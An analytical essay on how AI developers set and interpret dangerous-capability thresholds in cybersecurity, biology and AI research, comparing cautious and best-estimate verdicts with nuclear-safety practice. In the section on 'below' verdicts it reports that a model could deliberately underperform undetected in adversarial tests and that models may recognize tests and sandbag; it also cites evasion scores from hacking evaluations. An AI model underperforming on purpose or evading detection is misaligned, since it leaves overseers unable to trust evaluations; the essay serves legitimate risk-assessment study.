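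GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on this network. If the runs are independent, its success rate there is at least 78%, with 95% confidence. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. The AI Security Institute concludes that cyber capability has advanced rapidly since April 2026.

The test favored the models in some ways. The institute switched off their cyber safeguards, which is appropriate for measuring ability, but the result therefore doesn't show what an ordinary user could do. Thesis9 also notes that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching the network. The lack of defenders is probably the more serious limitation. In Irregular's evasion tests, GPT-6 Astra averaged 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, so the new model got much better at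 breaking into systems but barely improved at staying hidden. Its success rate could be much lower on a network with alert staff. These limitations affect how closely the test resembles a real attack, but nobody multiplied any scores to reach the verdict.

### Biology: doubt about the threshold

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stronger set of protections in its policy, outlined the previous October. These included vetting customers who needed looser controls, automatically filtering requests and answers, monitoring later for misuse, and much tighter security around the model's weights. The news site gentic.news reports that Anthropic activated ASL-3 without being certain that the model had reached the threshold. Under the rule-out standard then in force, that uncertainty was enough to activate ASL-3 without a large multiplier for hidden ability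 or future growth.

A month later, OpenAI took a similar position in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). It expected its coming models to reach High, although o3 was still below that threshold. OpenAI conceded that its assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon and could not definitively predict misuse. It chose to act early because it thought it unacceptable to wait for a biological attack. It had already put early versions of the new safeguards on o3, although its own framework did not require them for that model.

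More than a year later, OpenAI still described its High rating as a precaution. It gave GPT-6 Astra four written tests of laboratory troubleshooting and compared the scores with indicative thresholds based on the performance of human experts. Astra refused many of the questions, and OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer to get what it called a conservative upper bound. A more neutral method is to leave out the refused questions, which assumes that Astra would have done as well on them as on the rest. SecureBio did this in its own tests of Astra. The table compares the methods, with the fourth column calculated from the third and fifth.

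| Test | Indicative threshold | Refusals counted as wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41% | 43% | 45% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63% | 86% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% | 57% | 63% |

Astra scores above three of the four thresholds whether an assessor excludes refusals or counts them all as correct. OpenAI's cautious treatment of refusals raised the scores by two to seven points compared with the neutral method, but it changed no result. Only the result on the test of tacit knowledge, the know-how people usually learn by doing the work, depends on correcting for refusals at all. Astra apparently refused 16 of that test's 60 questions, and it would have passed if it had answered 10 of those 16 correctly.

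The precaution is therefore in what OpenAI infers from the scores. A model can beat experts on written questions about laboratory work without being able to guide a novice through the work itself. OpenAI hypothesizes that hands-on skill is one of the main obstacles for novices, and it acknowledges that studies with people in real laboratories might change its conclusion. It is also considering retiring the tests of tacit knowledge and unpublished protocols because they may now be too easy for models. That would leave one test on which Astra scores above the threshold and one on which it scores below.

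OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same High rating in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model scored slightly lower than its predecessor on the High-level biology tests. OpenAI's wording was firmer than in September, but these tests give no reason for greater confidence.

### The higher biological thresholds

If developers applied a 60-fold allowance everywhere, their models would probably have trouble staying below the higher biological thresholds too. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could complete the whole engineering cycle without human help. OpenAI gave Astra four tests that involved predicting the results of real experiments, such as how mutations change a protein's function. Astra scored below the indicative threshold on all four, and OpenAI concluded that it was not Critical.

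On the test of protein function, Astra scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60, and GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.30. Two more steps of 0.10 would reach the threshold. If equal multiples of effective compute add equal amounts to the score, a 60-fold allowance would cover both steps as long as each required no more than about 7.7 times as much effective compute (the square root of 60). An assessor who used the full stack might well have had to treat Astra as over the threshold on that test. On another test, which concerned viral shells used in gene therapy, Astra scored 0.528 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.529 against a threshold of 0.600. Because the score did not rise between the two models, an assessor has no upward trend to use in converting a multiple of effective compute into a higher score.

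OpenAI evidently did not apply such an allowance. It acknowledged that its tests give only a lower bound and that better prompting, fine-tuning or longer runs could bring out more ability, but it stated no margin for this. It ran these tests on versions of the model without refusals, so the results already account for one part of the elicitation gap. The indicative thresholds are also provisional, and OpenAI based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

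Anthropic reached a similar split verdict on Claude Mythos 5. According to gentic.news, the company concluded that the model met CB-1, its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for novel ones. Anthropic still deployed protections for both. It also judged Claude Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. The *System Card* (2026) for that model says that Anthropic releases it in two forms and that the general-use form, Claude Fable 5.1, has extra safeguards in high-risk areas such as biology.

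gentic.news draws the opposite lesson from the one that compounding suggests. It argues that thresholds for the most extreme abilities bias developers towards a verdict of "not crossed", and proposes intermediate warning levels to correct this. The argument is plausible for a threshold such as CB-2. Nobody will let a model help build a novel weapon to see whether it can, so conclusive evidence of a crossing is very hard to obtain, and a developer that waits for it will keep finding that the model is below. The bias disappears under a strict rule-out standard, which treats the same lack of evidence as a reason for caution. Anthropic's decision to add the protections anyway had much the same practical effect as a rule-out standard, without the formal verdict.

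### AI research: judged below, then over

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, the threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing it would have required the company to identify the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, because it was getting hard to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. It published the Opus 4.6 report alongside its determination.

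Under the rule-out standard then in force, a strict assessor could have reached the opposite verdict, because the case that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold rested partly on subjective judgment. If Anthropic had also added a 60-fold allowance, Opus 4.6 probably could not have passed. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy, and in April it clarified that its threshold for AI research referred to doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity. The February verdict therefore cannot be carried over to later models without checking which definition applies.

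OpenAI's verdicts changed faster. In September it judged GPT-6 Astra to be below High in AI self-improvement, its name for this area. Astra found and fixed 32 of 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to solve, which was still below the indicative threshold. As Mowshowitz reports, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, rated the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol below High but GPT-6.2 Astra as High, the first such model the company had offered to the public.

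These two verdicts came 75 days apart. At tenfold growth a year, effective compute would rise only about 1.6 times in that period. If GPT-6.2 Astra met the threshold on its own score, GPT-6 Astra could have stayed below an alarm set 60-fold under the threshold only if OpenAI had increased effective compute more than 60-fold between the two. Even without the growth allowance, which could be left out because both models were finished, the increase would have to be more than 15-fold. Neither increase is likely, so OpenAI was probably using a much smaller allowance than the one in the example.

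This inference has a gap, because OpenAI may have built the same hidden allowance into both verdicts. If it did, GPT-6 Astra could have fallen just below the threshold and GPT-6.2 Astra just above it, whatever the size of the allowance. An outsider can't tell how large the allowance was, if there was one, without knowing how OpenAI set its indicative thresholds.

### Which verdicts need the added caution

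The cybersecurity verdicts would be the same without any of the allowances. Astra is in the first of the three cases above, where the score alone puts the model over the threshold, so arguments about compounding will not change its verdict unless someone redefines the threshold.

The High and ASL-3 ratings in biology depend on caution, but the published reasoning mainly uses one kind, which is to err on the side of safety when it is unclear what test scores mean for real weapons. Without that caution, GPT-6 Astra's rating would be unresolved, but the model still couldn't be declared safe, because it beat expert-level thresholds on most of the tests. Better evidence about novices in laboratories could affect these ratings far more than correcting the arithmetic of compounding, which would make little difference.

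For models judged below a threshold, too little caution may be the larger danger. Mowshowitz doubts that the GPT-6.2 models deserve a Critical rating in biology but is not confident, partly because he worries they may recognize tests and deliberately underperform. The worry has some basis, because GPT-6 Astra could underperform without detection when OpenAI instructed it to do so in adversarial tests. That does not mean it underperformed in the biology tests. But an assessor who removed the elicitation margin from a "below" verdict to make it more accurate would first have to show that the model had not deliberately underperformed.

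## What a verdict tells us when almost every model receives it

A verdict is informative only if dangerous and harmless models tend to receive different verdicts. If an assessor's allowances are so large that they put nearly every model over the threshold, people learn very little about a model from its verdict. The verdict may still be a good basis for deciding on safeguards.

### Two tests on the same thousand models

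Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, so that a model nobody has tested has a 20% chance of being dangerous. A cautious test flags 99% of the dangerous models, but also 90% of the harmless ones. A best-estimate test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 15% of the harmless ones. (These rates are invented.)

| | Cautious test | Best-estimate test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 198 | 180 |
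| Harmless models flagged | 720 | 120 |
| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | 22% | 60% |
| Dangerous models cleared | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless models cleared | 80 | 680 |
| Chance that a cleared model is dangerous | 2.4% | 2.9% |

A flag from the cautious test raises the chance of danger from 20% to about 22%, while a flag from the best-estimate test raises it to 60%. The likelihood ratio explains the difference. It is the rate at which dangerous models get a given result, divided by the rate at which harmless models get it. For a flag, it is 99/90, or 1.1, on the cautious test and 90/15, or 6, on the best-estimate test. To update a belief, multiply the odds by the ratio:

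- odds before the test = 200/800 = 0.25
- odds after a cautious flag = 0.25 × 1.1 = 0.275, a probability of about 22%
- odds after a best-estimate flag = 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, a probability of 60%

A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged. People who disagree about the starting probability can still agree on the ratio. Someone who started at 50% would move to 52% after a cautious flag and to 86% after a best-estimate flag.

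Information theory combines both possible results into one figure, measured in bits. One bit is what you learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, as with a coin toss. If *p* is the probability that a model is dangerous, then:

- uncertainty = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)
- information in a verdict = uncertainty before the test − average uncertainty after it

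At 20%, the uncertainty is 0.72 bits. On average, the cautious test's verdict reduces it by about 0.02 bits, to 0.70, and the best-estimate test's verdict reduces it by about 0.30 bits, to 0.42. The best-estimate verdict therefore carries about 17 times as much information, though neither test settles the question.

### When a cautious test clears a model

The cautious test clears only 82 of the 1,000 models, but those results supply about 94% of its information. If it clears a model, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 20% to 2.4%, slightly lower than after a pass on the best-estimate test. Conservative analysis has traditionally been attractive because a pass is so informative. For example, if a reactor design stays within the limit even when every assumption is pessimistic, nobody needs to argue about the assumptions.

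However, a pass is this reassuring only if the test catches 99% of dangerous models. If it catches 95%, a cleared model has an 11% chance of being dangerous. The same four-point drop in the best-estimate test, from 90% to 86%, raises that chance only from 2.9% to 4%. The drop matters more for the cautious test because it clears so few harmless models that a few missed dangerous ones make up a large share of those it clears.

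Detection rates are hard to establish for the most extreme abilities. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines Anthropic's verdict that the model was below CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. The verdict rests mostly on the model's failures when experts and non-experts tried to get useful help from it. MCNAIR notes that these exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. A group that small gives little basis for estimating how often such an exercise would miss a dangerous model.

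### What the score still shows

The cautious and best-estimate tests could be the same measurement with two different pass marks. Suppose that the 1,000 models fall into three bands of scores:

| Score | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 80 | 2.4% |
| Middle | 18 | 600 | 2.9% |
| High | 180 | 120 | 60% |

The cautious test flags models in the middle and high bands, and the best-estimate test flags only those in the high band. If a developer announces only that the cautious test flagged its model, outsiders have to assign the model a 22% chance of being dangerous. If the developer also announces the band, they know whether the chance is 60% or 3%. Publishing the band restores the full 0.30 bits, and the developer can still put safeguards on every model the cautious test flags.

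The intermediate warning levels mentioned in the previous section would recover some of this information. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* (2026) suggests basing them on how far a model reduces the bottlenecks in making a weapon.

### When a missed danger costs far more than a false alarm

The main defense of the cautious test is that a developer has to choose safeguards, and a rule can lead to good choices even if its verdicts carry little information. Let *F* be the loss from putting safeguards on a harmless model, and *M* the loss from leaving them off a dangerous one, minus the cost of the safeguards. If a model has probability *p* of being dangerous, the expected loss is *pM* without safeguards and (1 − *p*)*F* with them. Safeguards are therefore worth adding when *p* is above the break-even probability, *F*/(*F* + *M*). (This is the earlier *c*/*L* rule, with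 *F* = *c* and *M* = *L* − *c*.) If both errors are equally bad, the break-even probability is 50%. If a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, it is 1%, so the developer is clearly right to add safeguards to a model with a 22% chance of being dangerous, even though the cautious flag moved that probability by only two points.

But at a break-even probability of 1%, an untested model needs safeguards too, and so does a model that the cautious test has cleared. The total cost of errors across the 1,000 models shows when each policy is best:

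| Policy | Total cost of errors | Cheapest when a missed danger costs |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for models the best-estimate test flags | 120*F* + 20*M* | Up to 33 times a false alarm |
| Safeguards for models the cautious test flags | 720*F* + 2*M* | 33 to 40 times |
| Safeguards for every model, without testing | 800*F* | More than 40 times |

(If a missed danger costs less than two-thirds as much as a false alarm, it is cheapest to add no safeguards at all.)

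With these numbers, the cautious test is the best choice only within a narrow range, because a model it clears is almost as likely to be dangerous as one in the middle band. If it missed only one dangerous model in 1,000, it would be the best choice whenever a miss was between 30 and 400 times worse than a false alarm. The argument that misses are worse than false alarms therefore justifies cautious action more easily than it justifies the cautious test. A developer who thinks a miss is 100 times worse needs either a test whose passes are extremely reliable or a policy of acting cautiously with every model, without testing.

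Anthropic already does something close to the last option. In a risk report from February 2026, Anthropic says it has required ASL-3 safeguards for every model whose general capabilities match or exceed those of Claude Opus 4. It uses automated tests to compare models and reserves its more expensive trials with people for models below the frontier, which might or might not need the safeguards. That is sensible if trials serve only to decide on safeguards, because there is then no reason to pay for a trial whose result cannot change the decision.

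For biology, the cost of a miss could be enormous. The same report cites estimates that Covid-19 caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths and reduced economic output by $13.8 trillion. Anthropic concludes that even a fairly modest increase in the risk of such an event deserves high priority. Suppose that a dangerous model without safeguards raised the chance of an equally costly pandemic by 1 in 10,000, and that safeguards cost $100 million. The expected loss from leaving a dangerous model unprotected would be about $1.4 billion, so safeguards would break even if the probability that the model is dangerous were about 7%. If the model raised the chance by 1 in 1,000, the break-even probability would be 0.7%. Only the $13.8 trillion is a real estimate, and the other inputs are hypothetical. Nobody knows the increase in pandemic risk well enough to choose between these figures, so the unequal-cost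 argument does not produce a precise rule.

False alarms also do harm, because dangerous biology and useful biology can look alike. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. A filter that blocks questions about such toxins could block similar research. Anthropic reduces this harm by exempting vetted users, and one large life sciences company can use up to 10,000 exemptions.

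The calculation also assumes that the safeguards work. If they prevent only half the expected loss, the break-even probability doubles. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for about 11 months, until April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run on its platforms for collecting human feedback. Roughly 50,000 people had access. Anthropic found no evidence of misuse, according to a news report on the trading platform Webull, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere.

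### The grey zone

Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of Anthropic's February 2026 policy, described in a personal commentary that month how hard it had been to establish whether biological risk was low or high. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it could no longer make a good enough case that the biological risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky called this in-between state a "grey zone" and expected developers to spend a long time in it.

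Anthropic used the phrase "zone of ambiguity" when it announced the policy. Its models passed most of its quick, easy tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that any given model was low-risk. But passing those tests was not strong evidence of high risk either. Anthropic had also supported "an extensive wet-lab trial", in which people handle real biological materials, and the results were still ambiguous.

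Neither Karnofsky nor Anthropic names the trial. The closest published match is the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The research group Active Site ran it, and its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, to which Anthropic belongs. It may not be the same trial, because Karnofsky described the results as forthcoming six days after this paper appeared.

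Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models of mid-2025 and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models' safety filters were off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that together represented the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions and unlimited attempts. Staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

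The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with access to models did (5.2%), as did five without access (6.6%). Models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69% of the group with models succeeded and 55% of the other group did, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

So few people finished that the main result is weak evidence. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to succeed, but only nine people across both groups did. Given that total, the observed split between the groups is about 0.4 times as likely if model access doubles the odds of success as if it makes no difference. Someone who thought those two possibilities equally likely before the trial should now put the chance of a doubling at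 about 30%.

The pass-or-fail measure also hid partial progress. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. Because that range includes both a slight reduction in success and a substantial benefit, it doesn't support a confident verdict of "safe" or "dangerous".

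Tests on a screen give much more alarming results than work in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On one virology test, novices with models scored 28%, compared with 5% for those without. In the Active Site laboratory trial, participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents.

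The trial may also have understated the danger. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and 40% of the group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, so better training might have helped them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case. The models are also out of date, since four new frontier models came out during the trial, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), a personal account by one of the trial's senior authors.

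METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, with several models in each, to check what results from the quicker tests mean. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which is small compared with the losses in the unequal-cost calculation. The plan only works if safeguards can be strengthened after release, which rules out models with public weights.

### Ranking models and tracking trends

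Anthropic's own figures show how much information a shared verdict leaves out. In a separate trial, the company gave people two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25%. The ASL-3 threshold was 2.8 times that score, or 70%.

| Model | Average score | Multiple of the internet group's score | Safeguards |
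|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 | ASL-2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 | ASL-3 |

Opus 4 scored below the threshold, but its uncertainty range extended above it, while Sonnet 4's did not. The scores therefore fit both decisions and show how close each model came to the threshold. The ASL-3 label doesn't show this, and by February 2026 Claude Opus 4.5, the more capable Opus 4.6 and two Sonnet models all had it.

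If every model exceeds a pass mark, exceeding it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and carries no information. This has happened with the human baseline on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems. Human experts score 22%, and all of Anthropic's models score higher. Anthropic still publishes the scores "to measure trend". Opus 4.6 scored 48%, while the highest score Anthropic lists for an ASL-2 model is 40%.

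Scores can also be compared when a developer changes its thresholds. Mowshowitz observes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's August report narrowed its definition of the threshold for novel biological weapons to models that can substitute for scarce human expertise. The results of an unchanged test are comparable before and after that change, even though the verdicts may not be.

A single score can still give a misleading ranking. Mowshowitz reports results from a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Claude Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased internal model scored 62.8%. Yet when Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it described the model as the most capable it had ever trained. On a broader index of capability, the internal model was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month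 of progress. Ranking models or following a trend therefore requires several scores and some idea of what each test measures.

### Persuading outsiders

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. In February 2026 it conceded that this had mostly not happened, because its own uncertainty about whether models had crossed the thresholds made for "a weak external case". Outsiders who know that a developer's rule flags 90% of harmless models should barely change their minds when it flags another model. Karnofsky feared that if Anthropic paused development on such evidence, people would mostly see it as crying wolf.

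The report that placed Anthropic's most capable models under ASL-3 also rated their contribution to catastrophic risk as "very low but not negligible". The two are compatible, because the rating takes the safeguards into account and the decision to add them was precautionary. But a government official who hears both may reasonably wonder whether anything needs to be done urgently.

High stakes can also distort the verdict. Anthropic's previous policy could have forced the company to pause if it found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he does not think the company made any unreasonable calls. Outsiders who suspect such pressure have reason to discount a "below" verdict too.

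Detailed evidence has had more success. According to METR, the Active Site result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters about the risk of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimates converged notably after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. They also predicted that the likelihood of such an outbreak would be twice as high if a future trial found that models made novices five times as successful. A government could use a forecast like that to decide in advance how to respond to a trial's result.

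## How conservative assumptions can understate risk

Nuclear analysts have found that conservative assumptions, which deliberately overstate danger, can leave a plant less safe than its operator believes. They can distort comparisons and draw attention to the wrong accident. Analysts can also rely on the same margin several times, or trust it to cover unrelated errors. All of these problems could occur in AI assessment too. Some have, but much of what this section says about AI is inferred from the nuclear cases.

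### Comparing two cautious numbers

Nuclear operators regularly take safety equipment out of service for maintenance. In the UK they often justify this with a "time at risk" argument, in which they accept a higher risk because it lasts only a short time. To make the argument properly, they need to know how much the risk rises while the equipment is out.

*Understanding Relative Risk* (El-Shanawany, 2014) describes an imaginary plant with two independent safety barriers. An accident happens only if both barriers fail when needed. During maintenance one barrier is missing, so an accident happens if the other fails. A conservative analyst puts each barrier's chance of failure at 0.01, while the best estimate is 0.001.

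| | Conservative | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure in normal running (both barriers) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Chance of failure during maintenance (one barrier) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Increase during maintenance | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| Share of annual risk from 12 hours' maintenance a year | 12% | 58% |
| Share of annual risk from 4 days' maintenance a year | 53% | 92% |

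Twelve hours of maintenance seem to contribute about an eighth of the year's risk under the conservative values, but they contribute more than half under the best estimate.

The algebra is short. If the missing barrier would have failed with probability *p*, and maintenance takes up a fraction *f* of the year, then:

- increase in risk during maintenance = 1/*p*
- maintenance's share of annual risk = *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)*p*)

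An analyst who overestimates *p* by a factor of ten therefore underestimates the increase by the same factor. The failure probability of the remaining barrier cancels out of both formulas, so a sound comparison needs a realistic estimate only for the equipment that staff plan to remove.

The conservative analyst still overstates every absolute risk, by a factor of 10 during maintenance, 100 in normal running and about 48 over the whole year. An operator who only compares the total with a fixed limit will therefore err on the safe side.

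The conservative figures become misleading when the operator uses them to decide what to improve. Suppose it can either halve the maintenance time or make a change that cuts the risk in normal running by a fifth. On the best estimate, halving the maintenance time reduces the annual risk by 29% and the other change reduces it by 8%. On the conservative figures, the reductions appear to be 6% and 18%, so the operator would choose the less effective option.

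El-Shanawany leaves out causes that disable both barriers at once, and including them can shrink the distortion considerably. If 1% of each barrier's failures come from a shared cause, such as a power cut, maintenance actually multiplies the risk by about 91 and the conservative analyst calculates 50, so the error is less than twofold instead of tenfold.

The AI counterpart is an inference from this arithmetic, not a documented failure. Suppose that an assessor cautiously assumes that a filter misses half of all harmful requests, when it really misses 2%. Switching the filter off would then appear to double the number of harmful requests that get through, while the true increase would be 50-fold. An assessor who relied on the cautious figure would see little urgency in a lapse like the 11 months in which Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run on its contractor platforms. (Nothing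 suggests that Anthropic reasoned this way.)

A cautious baseline can also lead an assessor to underestimate how much risk a new model adds, even in absolute terms. Suppose a group of attackers has a 5% chance of success with existing tools and would have a 40% chance with the new model, an increase of 35 percentage points. If the assessor puts the existing chance at 90% to be safe, the model can appear to add at most 10 points, because no probability exceeds 100%.

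A cautious estimate of the risk a new model adds uses a high figure for that model and a low one for the baseline. OpenAI's gpt-oss study happened to use a low baseline, because the team did not fine-tune the rival open models it used for comparison. But someone who used the same baseline to assess how dangerous the world already is would understate the risk.

### Preparing for the wrong accident

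*IAEA SSG-2* (Dusic, D'Auria and colleagues, 2010), a paper presenting the agency's 2009 guide to reactor safety analysis, notes that one set of conservative values does not necessarily give conservative results for every safety parameter. Analysts have to choose the values again for each type of accident and each limit.

The IAEA warned in its 2009 guide, which it has since replaced, that cautious inputs may also lead analysts to predict the wrong progression of events or unrealistic timescales. Analysts may then overlook the sequences that matter most for safety.

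In a small example, two staff members of the Canadian nuclear regulator simulated a small break in the cooling circuit of a CANDU reactor, a Canadian design (Mesmous and Kowalski, 2011, *Approach to Conservative Deterministic Safety Analysis for Design Basis Accidents*). Either low pressure in the cooling circuit or a low water level in the pressurizer, the vessel that controls that pressure, can trigger a shutdown. The shutdown has to come before dryout, when the fuel loses its cooling film of water and can overheat.

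Mesmous and Kowalski ran the simulation with plant conditions at their worst permitted values, as Canadian operators usually do, and then with best-estimate values. They also used their own method, which starts from realistic values and adds allowances for errors in the simulation and the plant's instruments. The table gives the times in seconds after the break.

| | Worst permitted values | Best estimate | New method |
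|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pressure signal | 42.2 | 41.9 | 59.4 |
| Low-level signal | 63.3 | 21.1 | 43.8 |
| Dryout | 76 | 152.7 | 104 |
| Time between the later signal and dryout | 12.7 | 110.8 | 44.6 |

(The paper gives 12.3 for the first figure in the last row, but its own times give 12.7.)

With the worst permitted values, the simulation predicts dryout about twice as early as on the best estimate, which is cautious. But those values also reverse the order of the signals, moving the low-level signal from first, at 21 seconds, to last, at 63 seconds. This makes no difference if the only question is whether the reactor shuts down in time, but it could matter a great deal to someone who used the simulation to teach control room staff what to expect.

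A mistaken picture of the likely accident contributed to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), regulators and the industry had asked what the worst possible equipment failure was and studied the break of a huge cooling pipe in great detail. They came to think that if they could control such breaks, they did not need to worry about "less important" accidents.

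But small and large breaks differ in more than severity. A large break develops so quickly that equipment has to respond automatically, while a small one can develop slowly enough for the outcome to depend on people. At Three Mile Island, fairly minor equipment failures confused the staff, whose mistakes turned a minor incident into a major accident. The President's Commission also noted that combinations of small failures are likely to happen much more often than huge ones.

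The assumed timescale was also wrong. During licensing, the plant's owner and the regulator had agreed that hydrogen in the containment building would take weeks to reach a significant concentration after a large break. The President's Commission reported that the accident produced a significant amount within 10 hours, and that the people managing it were unprepared.

Analysts had left the operators out of their calculations to be cautious. Roger Mattson, a senior official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, described the prevailing view of the operator to the investigators: "if you discounted him, it was a measure of conservatism." Leaving operators out is conservative only if they cannot make an accident worse. Because analysts had assumed this, they had little reason to study how operators might do so.

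Pigford, one of the commissioners, thought the report needed a qualification. In *Supplemental View*, he accepted that small breaks needed more emphasis but noted that analysts had studied and predicted this type of accident before 1979. The failure therefore had more to do with priorities than with ignorance. In AI, extra caution about one danger is also most likely to do harm by distorting priorities.

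Caution can even create a hazard. The Safety Case Forum describes a tank of radioactive liquid that generates its own heat. Its designers fitted four cooling coils, enough for the hottest liquid they expected, and gave little or no thought to overcooling. In operation, the tank got too cold. Staff took two coils out of service, ran the other two at low flow and wrote an instruction for returning the idle coils to service.

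Nobody considered that an idle coil might leak. Radioactive liquid could then have filled it, and restarting the coil would have carried the liquid outside the shielding. This hazard existed only because the designers had prepared for too much heat. A later safety review found the problem, and the operator withdrew the instruction before anyone measured an unusual dose rate.

A more ordinary problem is that conservative assumptions can delay improvements. At another site, staff wanted to move radioactive packages out of a store to improve security. They believed they needed a robot because they had based their assessment on the package with the highest dose rate. Considering the full range of packages showed that workers could move them safely by hand, so the site improved security significantly earlier. The Safety Case Forum also warns that overcautious accident analysis can require so many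 extra inspections that workers' radiation exposure from them outweighs the benefit.

### Where AI developers direct their effort

In AI, there is some firsthand testimony that a cautious policy can skew priorities. Karnofsky credits a former Anthropic policy with making the company's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. But he is unsure whether this was worth the effort, and asks whether moderate resistance across more topics might be better than strong resistance on a few.

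Karnofsky has a similar worry about security. To protect its model weights, Anthropic put a lot of work into limiting how fast data can leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal a very large file. He considers this a reasonable bet, but fears it drew resources away from many small, unglamorous improvements that would protect against a wider range of attacks. This is the judgment of one well-placed insider, and he does not identify any resulting harm.

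The pressure Karnofsky felt to find that models were below the higher thresholds, mentioned in the previous section, is part of what he calls "distortive pressure" on risk assessment. Even if Anthropic resisted it, such pressure could defeat the purpose of a cautious rule. If a developer sets a threshold five times lower than necessary and staff then lean towards estimates that are five times too low, the caution has disappeared, but the policy looks as strict as ever. (The factor of five is invented.)

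The break-in at Hugging Face shows that an AI incident can come from a source that receives less attention, in this case an unreleased model that OpenAI was not monitoring. The parallel with Three Mile Island is only partial, because there is no evidence that OpenAI's precautions for released models caused it to neglect internal ones.

Test conditions may repeat the mistake about operators, although this is an inference. Assessors test versions of a model without refusals because they assume that refusals can only reduce the danger. That is a good assumption when the danger comes from a hostile user seeking instructions. But the training that adds refusals also changes the model in other ways. If the danger comes from the model's own behavior, testing the version without refusals could miss a fault that only the released version has.

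### Spending one margin several times

When an engineer finds a problem in an existing safety analysis, it is easy to answer that the analysis was conservative enough to cover it. That may well be true the first time. The Safety Case Forum warns that operators sometimes give this answer to one problem after another, until they have used up the original conservatism and the overall argument has become optimistic.

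Conservative assumptions can lead engineers to understate risk even when no single decision is a mistake. In one invented case, the limit on some quantity is 100, the conservative calculation gives 90, and the true value is 60, so the calculation contains 30 points of hidden conservatism. Over several years, engineers discover three problems that each raise the true value by 15. Each time, they correctly note that 15 is less than 30 and leave the calculation unchanged. After the third problem, the true value is 105, which is over the limit, but the official figure is still 90.

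Planned changes can use up a margin in the same way. The 2009 IAEA guide called for special care when an operator combines changes such as raising a plant's power, using its fuel for longer and extending the plant's life. Separate analyses of these changes could each rely on the same margin.

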